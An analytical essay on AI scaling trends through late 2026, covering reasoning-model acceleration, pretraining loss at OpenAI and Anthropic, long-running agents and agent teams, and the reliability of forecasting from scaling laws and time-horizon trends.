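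On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The higher start looks like the effect of a new method, and the faster rise is what one would expect if developers then scaled it quickly. But several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the researchers could not establish a growth rate.

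WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their RL on tasks of this kind. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which are natural targets for RL, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated tests would be. Progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check.

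The date of the change is less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. It dated a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October. Estimated breakpoints are imprecise when a trend rests on a few models, so April may be too early. Or developers may have used RL with checkable answers before they trained models to write out long reasoning, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggested. The commenter's evidence is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software engineering for its time.

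Epoch AI's test, which separates reasoning models from other models, shows that a faster trend accompanied the arrival of RL, longer thinking and the use of more compute when running models. These changes came over the same few months, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How much of the gain was longer output?

Toby Ord has tried to divide that credit, and he attributes most of the gain to longer output. In his example, a model learned through RL to use about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its improvement came from using them. If this example is typical, much of the progress since 2024 came from longer output, which users pay for every time they ask a question.

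The result depends on the order in which one counts the two changes. Suppose a model's scores on a test were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 25% |
| After RL | 30% | 80% |

The total gain is 60 points. If RL is counted first, it gets 10 points and longer answers get the other 50. If longer answers are counted first, they get 5 points and RL gets 55. Both calculations are correct, but 45 of the 60 points appear only when the developer makes both changes, so how to divide those 45 is a matter of convention.

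Ord's method counts RL first, so it attributes to longer output any gains that depend on both. Those gains are probably large, because Minerva's improvement from repeated sampling soon levelled off, whereas RL let o1 keep improving as its reasoning got longer.

Anthropic's figures also limit how far Ord's estimate extends. Of the 10.5 points its Sonnet models gained at constant loss, about 3 came before the company offered long reasoning. The remaining 7.6 reflect both long reasoning and whatever else Anthropic changed in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so long reasoning contributed at most that much.

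Which division is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone estimating the cost of using a model should count longer output separately, as Ord does. Someone forecasting the next model needs to know whether making output even longer will help, which depends largely on how much more RL the developer does.

### OpenAI's faster fall in loss since February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models over time, leaving out the unreleased model at the end of the series. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached a loss of 0.761, and the unreleased model reached 0.732.

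The change could be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Ord was concerned about this, and that OpenAI acknowledged how little code it had held out for the test. Mowshowitz himself doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the chart. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those results make it less likely that the gain exists only on OpenAI's test code, although RL and longer thinking must also have contributed to them.

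The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes this in *gw's Shortform* and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing capacity than its recent pretraining runs had used. Once it had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and the unused compute together. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months, which left time for one more large run and perhaps some that overlapped.

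A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the size of the fall. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, but suppose it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to Astra's 0.761 then cuts the loss above that floor by 36 to 48%. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.15, that would take about 20 to 80 times the compute with the same method. Two years of algorithmic progress at the commonly quoted threefold a year would be equivalent to 9 times the compute, so larger training runs would have to provide the remaining factor of 2 to 9. Both the exponent and the rate come from other kinds of text, so the calculation only shows that OpenAI need not have discovered a new scaling regime.

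A catch-up would also make the ratio of 7.1 a poor guide to how much the research sped up. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra in November 2026. The rate was about half that average before February 2026 and about four times that average afterward. A company that made steady progress in the laboratory but delayed using it would produce the same bend in the chart. The change of tokenizer may also make the flat stretch look even flatter.

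Anthropic's losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. They then fell about twice as fast, to 0.225 for November's best internal model. The acceleration is smaller among released models alone, the best of which, Fable 5.2, is at 0.237. If some discovery had made pretraining seven times faster across the industry, Anthropic's losses should have fallen even faster than this. Much of OpenAI's acceleration therefore seems specific to OpenAI.

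This evidence doesn't prove that research progress was steady. AI systems may have helped researchers find improvements faster, and a new method may have made the pretraining curve steeper. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pretraining keeps improving, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI moved down its old curve or onto a new one. Raschka expects some of the gains to come from unglamorous work, such as choosing how much code to include in the training text.

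Capability scores haven't accelerated nearly as much as OpenAI's improvements in pretraining loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers offered an explanation, which METR describes as a hypothesis. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a skill that affects a model's score on an index such as ECI but not its pretraining loss. A model that benefited less from thinking at length could therefore have a much better loss but only an ordinary gain in its score.

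The sources of progress may also have changed while the overall rate stayed about the same. Through 2025, OpenAI's scores rose although its loss was almost flat, so most of the gains came from RL and longer thinking. Epoch AI had warned that RL might give smaller gains once RL compute caught up with total training compute. If that began to happen in 2026, better pretraining could have made up the difference. Testing this would require knowing each model's RL compute, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

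### How much did Anthropic gain without larger training runs?

Kaplan says rapid algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people outside the company tend to overestimate its training compute.

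That threshold is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Under Hoffmann's exponent, five times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 21%, compared with almost half from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Larger training runs can therefore explain only a small part of the difference between a GPT-4-class model and a Claude model of 2026. If outside estimates of Anthropic's compute were too high, studies that relied on them also overestimated how much scale contributed relative to methods.

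Scale-dependent innovations can't justify the larger role for compute in this case. Even the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the largest such effect in Gundlach's reconstruction, would grow by only 60 to 70% across a fivefold increase in compute. If Anthropic's models of 2023 and 2024 used roughly as much compute as GPT-4, most of Anthropic's later gains must have come from methods it had not used before, rather than from old methods becoming more valuable at a larger scale.

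Algorithmic progress in Kaplan's sense covers much more than the second route. It can include better training text, more efficient network designs and improvements in RL. Some of these lower the pretraining curve without making it steeper. His statement shows that Anthropic did not get ahead mainly through larger training runs, but not how often the company found a new scaling regime.

It also describes only the final training run. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If a laboratory uses compute to run thousands of small experiments and finds a better training recipe, the gain counts as algorithmic when only final training runs are compared.

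### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new family larger than its Opus models. The model appeared to be well above Anthropic's previous trend. Its size suggests that the gain came from the first route, but one large step along an old curve would not explain why Anthropic's scores kept rising quickly afterwards.

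dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user, redrew METR's chart of AECI scores to test different descriptions of the trend. METR had rejected the idea that Mythos was only a one-off jump. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the data well, once dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models. Dprkay suspects that the larger model caused the jump and that Anthropic's own use of it then sped up research, but also expects a fairly long delay before such help would show up in new models.

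*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous AI researcher, includes a 2026 comment that places the change earlier. In the public ECI data, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best score never rose four times as fast as before, as it would have if the second speedup had compounded the first. The comment therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was the same large-scale RL effect that OpenAI had seen a year earlier, which would leave less need to explain it by AI systems helping with AI research.

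Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicates this explanation, because Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, months before the company's trend changed. The delay would make sense if Anthropic used little RL at first and scaled it up later in the year, but it has not published the figures that would show this.

The AECI scores are too sparse to show which of the two descriptions is right. Anthropic's scores rose about 16 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, they would have reached about 161 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored 169.9, which suggests a jump of about 8 points. But if the rate rose in November 2025 to 30 points a year, close to the rate in METR's chart, the trend would have reached 170 in June without a jump.

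The size of the apparent jump also depends on which version of the index is used. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public version. Anthropic's version shares few benchmarks with the public data, so the two scales are only weakly linked. Part of the apparent jump could reflect the abilities that Anthropic's internal benchmarks emphasise.

Anthropic's losses help with the months after Mythos Preview, when its scores kept climbing.

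| Model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| First internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Second internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Third internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Mythos Preview had the same loss as Fable 5, and Fable 5.1's loss was only 0.002 lower. The 4.7-point gain between the two Fable models, a rate of about 28 points a year, must therefore have come almost entirely after pretraining. This is consistent with Anthropic first pretraining a stronger model and then using RL to get more out of it. The first step would follow the old curve, and the second would depend on both RL and the stronger pretrained model.

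Opus 5.5 scored higher than August's internal model despite having a higher loss, just as o3 had beaten GPT-4.5. Fable 5.2, with a loss of 0.237 and an AECI of 179.4, scored 3.6 points higher than the August model at almost the same loss. From August to November, the internal models' loss fell by 0.013 and their AECI rose by 10.5 points. No two of these internal models have the same loss, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from pretraining.

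## Do long-running agents and teams of agents form a third curve?

OpenAI's o1 worked on a problem for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the company's model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. According to slides from Stanford CS224R, today's systems work for days or weeks. These systems are agents, which are language models that repeatedly act through tools such as a command line and check the result. Some split the work among many copies of a model. The measurements so far suggest that a long run by one agent mostly extends the test-time curve that o1 made public. Teams add a new resource, but nobody has found a curve for it that holds across tasks.

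### Gains beyond the training range

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two cases that look alike from outside. Suppose a model never used more than 100,000 tokens on a task during RL. In the first case, extra tokens help users only up to about 100,000. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps rising at a million tokens or more. Writing in November 2026, he thought that o1 and R1 were examples of the first case, and that laboratories had begun to master the second only in the previous year, and perhaps only in some subjects.

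A single very long training task would raise the apparent limit, though the model would learn little from it. Tillman therefore sets the limit, N, so that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of training compute. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those the earlier curve would have given:

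performance at C = f(N) + p·[f(C) − f(N)]

C is the compute spent on the task, and f is a curve fitted to results below N. If p = 1, the old curve continues unchanged, and if p = 0, it goes flat.

Suppose the model scores 50% at Tillman's example of 100,000 training tokens, after gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase (the scores are invented).

| Tokens per task | No extrapolation | Slope 0.5, ceiling 20 | Slope 1, no ceiling |
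|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 2 million | 50% | 56.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 50% | 56.5% | 70% |

At a slope of 0.5, gaining ten more points would take a hundredfold increase in tokens instead of a tenfold one. With a ceiling of 20, the model would never gain those ten points.

If a model can't extrapolate to more thinking than it was trained with, a developer who wants ten times as much thinking to be useful has to train on tasks that use ten times as much, so each RL attempt takes about ten times more compute. A developer whose model does extrapolate needs the extra compute only for the problems they choose to use it on, and could get results well beyond anything the model achieved in training.

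### What larger token budgets show

Laboratories don't publish how much compute they use per training task, so outsiders can't measure Tillman's ceiling or slope. Outsiders can only raise a model's budget and see whether it does better. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that until recently a larger budget rarely helped on hacking tasks. Models lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long runs. Since November 2025, newer models have productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

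AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the tests to other subjects. On hacking tasks, raising the best models' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted their estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI's horizon requires an 80% success rate, stricter than METR's 50%. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

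Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a system may use more compute because it is doing longer tasks, or because it uses more for each hour of human work it replaces. AISI's figures reflect both. The token budget rose 20-fold and the time horizon sevenfold, so the budget per hour of human work rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. Most of the increase in the total budget went with longer tasks, which the agent could not have finished under a small cap. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

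The gains vary by subject. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an attack. Tillman similarly expects high ceilings in mathematics and hacking, because incremental progress is easy to recognise there.

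None of this proves that compute extrapolation exists. Developers may have trained their newer models on much longer tasks, which would raise N and produce the same curves without extrapolation. Better software around the model could also explain part of the change. The tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed up to 30 million tokens per run, although some of the models could take in only 200,000 at once. The software made this possible by replacing earlier work with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. It also let the model revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times.

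### ByteDance's EdgeBench

The broadest measurement of long runs is *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group. It covers 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, which took human experts an average of 57 hours each. Five models attempted each task three times, for 12 hours each time. Agents could run their own tests freely and submit work to a separate judge, which scored it on hidden cases and returned feedback. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so an agent could keep what it learned only in its files, notes and context.

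The researchers increased the running time and recorded the best score so far. On single tasks, progress often stalled for hours and then jumped. Averaged over all the tasks, it followed a smooth S-shaped curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

This is the formula Khatri and colleagues fitted to RL, with running time t in place of compute and a starting score of zero. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets the steepness.

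| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu AI) | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The gains from running longer were already shrinking within the test. Doubling the time from 2 to 4 hours raised Opus 4.8's score by 6.7 points, and doubling it again to 8 hours added 4.1. After 2 hours Opus 4.8 had almost the score that GPT-5.4 reached after 12, so switching to the better model raised the score about as much as running GPT-5.4 six times as long.

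Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest with a typical error below one point, although this extrapolated over less than a doubling of time. The formula also fitted runs of 28 and 72 hours, on fewer tasks and models. A straight line against the logarithm of time had almost twice the formula's error (0.72 points compared with 0.39). But three other S-shaped formulas did nearly as well, with errors of about 0.40, so the data support the S shape much more than this particular formula.

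ByteDance's team also offers a theory of the shape. It treats a task as a network of parts, in which each solved part makes its neighbours easier to solve. Progress is slow at first because little is solved, and slow at the end because little remains. If x is the share of the score already won, then

dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

and solving this equation gives the S-curve. The logarithm of time comes from an assumption that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search. The researchers say the law can fail where a task has strong bottlenecks.

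Agents that run longer also have more chances to get lucky. To separate luck from learning, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six fresh two-hour attempts with only the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts scored 36.1, so experience within the run improved results beyond what repeated sampling achieved.

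*EdgeBench*'s most quoted figure is a trend across model release dates. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the gain in the first two hours doubled about every three months across models released since September 2025. Each model had the same two hours, and better pretraining, more RL or better tools could all have caused the trend. Chen (2026), in *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, instead describes it as agents doubling their learning speed by interacting with their surroundings for long periods.

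### Adding agents

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so a long enough chain of thought takes too long to be useful. Agents working in parallel can use the same amount of compute in less time, but whether they use it well depends heavily on the task.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and compute the same. Teams did worse when their way of coordinating didn't suit the task. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) tested copies of one model working in sequence and found that the best number of agents depended on the type of task. Li attributes the losses in larger teams more to coordination overhead than to the difficulty of handling long text. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents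 on 16 research tasks. Bigger teams usually did better, but three agents beat five with one model, and five overtook seven after about the fifth task with another.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after people's tendency to contribute less as their group grows, offers a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team supply independent evidence. In some teams that number keeps growing as agents are added, and in others it reaches a hard ceiling. The ceiling can be low. If every pair of agents has errors with correlation ρ, a standard statistical formula gives the average of N answers the worth of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten agents count as 3.6 and ten thousand as just under 5.

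That calculation applies to agents that all answer the same question. Agents that divide up a problem can do much better, as *WybeCoder* (2026) found in tests on writing programs that come with proofs of correctness. In one version, agents worked on separate subgoals and shared their progress. With GPT-5, giving more compute to a single team was better than starting a second, independent team up to about 1,200 model calls. For agents working sequentially, the switch came at about 22 calls. On one benchmark, dividing the work therefore extended the useful range more than fiftyfold.

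*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research, comes closest to a scaling law for teams. It models the score from the number of agents, N, and the running time, t:

P = 100·g/(g + 1), where g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ come from the fit. Because g multiplies a term for time by a term for agents, extra agents add little if each has hardly any time to work. The logarithm also means that each further gain takes many more agents. If β were 1, going from 3 agents to 15 would double g, but doubling it again would take 255. Those two steps would raise a score of 50 to 67 and then to 80.

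This formula is designed to rise with the number of agents and approach a perfect score, regardless of the measurements. It therefore can't represent a lower ceiling on scores or the cases in which a smaller team won.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI has used agents on a far larger scale than any of these experiments did. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that smooth solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, and the proof comes with a version for the proof-checking language Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the run used 10,000 agents and lasted 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work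 for one agent.

The run shows that a very large team of agents can solve a major problem, but a single data point can't show how performance grows with the number of agents. A thousand agents might have found the proof in the same week, or 5,000 might have failed. OpenAI also used an internal model, so the result can't be credited to team size alone. Judging the run only by whether it produced a complete proof also hides partial progress, as all-or-nothing scoring does on a benchmark.

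The method's origin is also disputed. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If people supplied a key idea, the run is weaker evidence of what the agents could find by themselves.

To turn this kind of success into a curve, a laboratory would have to give one model many problems of varying difficulty, change the number of agents, and record the total tokens and the number of failures.

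### A new regime, or the test-time curve with better tools?

When developers run a single agent for longer, they are increasing test-time compute, as they did with o1. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levelled off in every release period it examined. The largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much test-time compute. Jones's figure for Hex was 15, and Ord's estimate works out at about 32, so the trade-off looks similar for newer and older models.

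Tools can explain much of the growth in useful budgets. An agent that saves its work and summarises what it has done can keep going where an earlier one would have lost track of its task. *EdgeBench* gives some support to this view. With a context window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points more after two hours and 4.4 points more after twelve. Its scores followed the same kind of S-curve with both windows, but the curve was higher with the larger one.

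The case for a new regime is that older models stopped improving at roughly their training length, while newer ones may keep improving at many times that length. If they do, a forecast based on the older models would have been badly wrong, because it would have shown no gains beyond the training length. That would be a different curve, even if the resource has the same name. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from the same increase in budget also supports a new regime, although it seems to conflict with the lack of any trend in gain per token. The two results may differ because AISI's evidence is strongest on hacking, where agents can check their work.

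On balance, long runs look more like a continuation than a third curve. Their returns follow a familiar S-shape, and longer training tasks and better tools could explain the wider range without any compute extrapolation. This conclusion could change if a laboratory published N for one of its models.

Teams have a better claim to be something new, because the number of agents working together is a separate resource from the length of one agent's reasoning. *WybeCoder* shows that a well-designed team can use compute that a sequential agent would waste. But a scaling regime also needs a consistent curve, and so far the measured curve rises in some experiments and turns down in others, depending on the task, the model and how the agents share their work.

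## How well does extrapolating an established curve forecast the next models?

A forecaster who expects developers to stay on a known curve can predict the next model's capabilities in three steps: project how much compute the developer will use, apply a scaling law to get the pretraining loss, and estimate what a model with that loss could do. Each step introduces error, and the last is the least reliable. Many forecasters skip all three and extend a trend in capability scores over time. Since 2025, these trend forecasts have got the direction of progress right, but some have been wrong about its size by a factor of five or more.

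### Projecting the compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 operations in March 2023, that rate gives about 3 × 10^26 in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used a little more than the projected amount and GPT-4.5 used about a fifth of it.

The same rate gives about 2 × 10^27 by mid-2026. Kaplan puts most Claude models of that year, including some that advanced the frontier, at under 10^26, so the projection was at least about 20 times too high for them. The trend predicted the size of the largest training run fairly well but was a poor guide to how much compute the best models would use.

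The physical limits are much higher than either figure. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that training runs could reach about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI expected electric power and chip production to be the tightest limits, and thought developers would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. If a run of 10^27 operations needs at least 200,000 chips for months, as Josh You estimated, a run of 2 × 10^29 would need at least 40 million of the same chips over the same period.

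Text could run short sooner. Hoffmann's recipe uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need a model with about 40 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens. A developer could repeat text, generate it with other models or add images and video, but Hoffmann's formula counts every training token as new. It predicts the same benefit from a trillion fresh tokens as from a trillion that the model has already been trained on four times, so forecasting beyond this point requires a different law.

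### Fitting the law

Small choices in fitting a scaling law can greatly change a long extrapolation. The essay *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) discusses a disagreement between Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's over how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan's team found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and Hoffmann's team found roughly C^0.5. If the budget grows ten-thousandfold, Kaplan's rule multiplies the parameters by about 830 and the tokens by 12, while Hoffmann's multiplies both by 100. If Hoffmann's team is right, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule would build a model eight times too large and train it on an eighth of the text it needs.

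The causes were mundane. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news article, Kaplan's team trained models of every size on about 130 billion tokens, which was plenty for the small models but too little for the large ones. When other researchers refitted the Hoffmann team's data in 2024, they found that this team had also made a mistake. Its code averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the errors look so small that the fitting software stopped before it reached the best answer.

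Leaving out the loss floor can do even more damage. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites Hoffmann's law in terms of compute alone:

L = 1.69 + 514.5/C^0.156 + 560.2/C^0.1512

Suppose this curve is exactly right, but a forecaster has results only from small runs and fits a power law without a floor to the true losses at 10^19 and 10^21 operations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | True loss | Forecast without a floor |
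|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10^20 | 2.61 | 2.65 |
| 10^21 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 10^23 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| 10^25 | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| 10^27 | 1.77 | 1.10 |

Between the two fitted points, the curves differ by at most about 1.5%, a gap that a few noisy training runs might not reveal. At 10^25 operations, the forecast is already well below the floor of 1.69, so no model could match the forecast. The forecaster's exponent is 0.054, close to the 0.050 that Kaplan's team found when it also left out the floor. Liu also notes in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that early fits without a floor gave biased exponents.

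Even when the fit includes a loss floor, the exponent is never known exactly. If α is 0.15, give or take 10%, a ten-thousandfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss to between 22% and 29% of its starting value, a usefully narrow range. But cutting the reducible loss to a quarter could take anywhere from about 4,500 to 29,000 times the starting compute. A forecast of the loss at a given budget is therefore much more reliable than a forecast of the budget, or the date, at which the loss will reach a given level.

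Forecasts improve when the fit includes losses recorded partway through training as well as final losses, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which fitted more than 1,000 laws to 485 published models. But the law also depends on the training text. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a dataset, prepared by removing duplicates, filtering, or having a language model rewrite the text. These changes altered the scaling behaviour, so a law fitted to models trained on last year's data may not hold for models trained on this year's.

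OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss shows how accurate extrapolation can be when a developer controls the training recipe and runs its own small models, two advantages that outsiders lack.

### From loss to abilities

If a developer increases training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the formula above gives a fall in loss from 1.85 to 1.80. Between Gopher and Chinchilla, loss fell by the same amount and the MMLU score rose by 7.6 percentage points. But GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, so two more gains of that size would take it past 100%. The forecaster has to switch to a harder test, and nobody has yet measured how scores on that test change with loss.

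When results are well behaved, the average error rate over many benchmarks follows a simple formula:

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

L is the loss, ε is the error rate of a model that only guesses, and k and γ are constants that researchers fit to results from smaller models. The average error across tests can fall smoothly even when the error on individual tests does not. On some tests, models score at chance until their loss falls below a threshold, as Du's team found for MMLU. On others, larger models do worse before they do better. A forecast of the average is therefore little help in predicting any one ability, such as writing a working exploit or finding a proof.

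The loss is an average over different kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 operations and tracked the gaps between kinds of text instead of the overall loss. They found that the overall loss improved smoothly but the gains were uneven across kinds of text, so two models with the same average loss could still differ on the subject a user cares about. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues more broadly that even when researchers extrapolate loss successfully, it isn't clear what the result means for a model's behaviour.

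Reinforcement learning also makes forecasts from pretraining loss less reliable. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores differ by 22 points on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster in 2023 who knew exactly what o3's pretraining loss would be would have predicted a model about as capable as GPT-4o.

### Extending the capability trend instead

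Plotting a capability score against the release date avoids all three steps. The trend already includes the effects of larger budgets, better recipes, reinforcement learning and longer thinking, in whatever mixture developers have used. A forecaster doesn't need to know any lab's compute or loss, and the line may stay straight if one source of progress slows while another speeds up. The method assumes that the mixture will keep producing gains at the same rate, and forecasters can't tell from the chart when that will stop being true.

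The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons. METR found that how long a task takes a human expert strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Models at the time almost always completed tasks that take people a few minutes and rarely completed those that take more than about four hours. Since 2019, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

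Growth has since been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated figures, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at 3.6 months after METR's November 2026 update and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

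Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, the seven-month trend allows three doublings by November 2026, which gives just under 7 hours. Doubling every 3.5 months allows six, which gives 53 hours. A 40-hour week is much closer to 53 hours. Other forecasts for the same period also missed, some too high and others too low.

| Forecast or scenario | Time horizon it implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
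| METR's seven-month doubling, extended from early 2025 | 7 hours in November 2026 | About a working week |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025 (GPT-5) |
| Cotra's forecast of January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |

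Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why 8 hours had seemed possible. Laboratories were scaling up reinforcement learning, and he thought that this and larger training runs might produce very fast progress on programming tasks that a computer can check. Instead, he found no very large jumps and a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record.

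The GPT-5 results come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread. A commenter there read the 4-hour figure off a chart for *AI 2027*, which assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. Reaching 4 hours would have required a nearly tenfold increase over GPT-5 in about four months.

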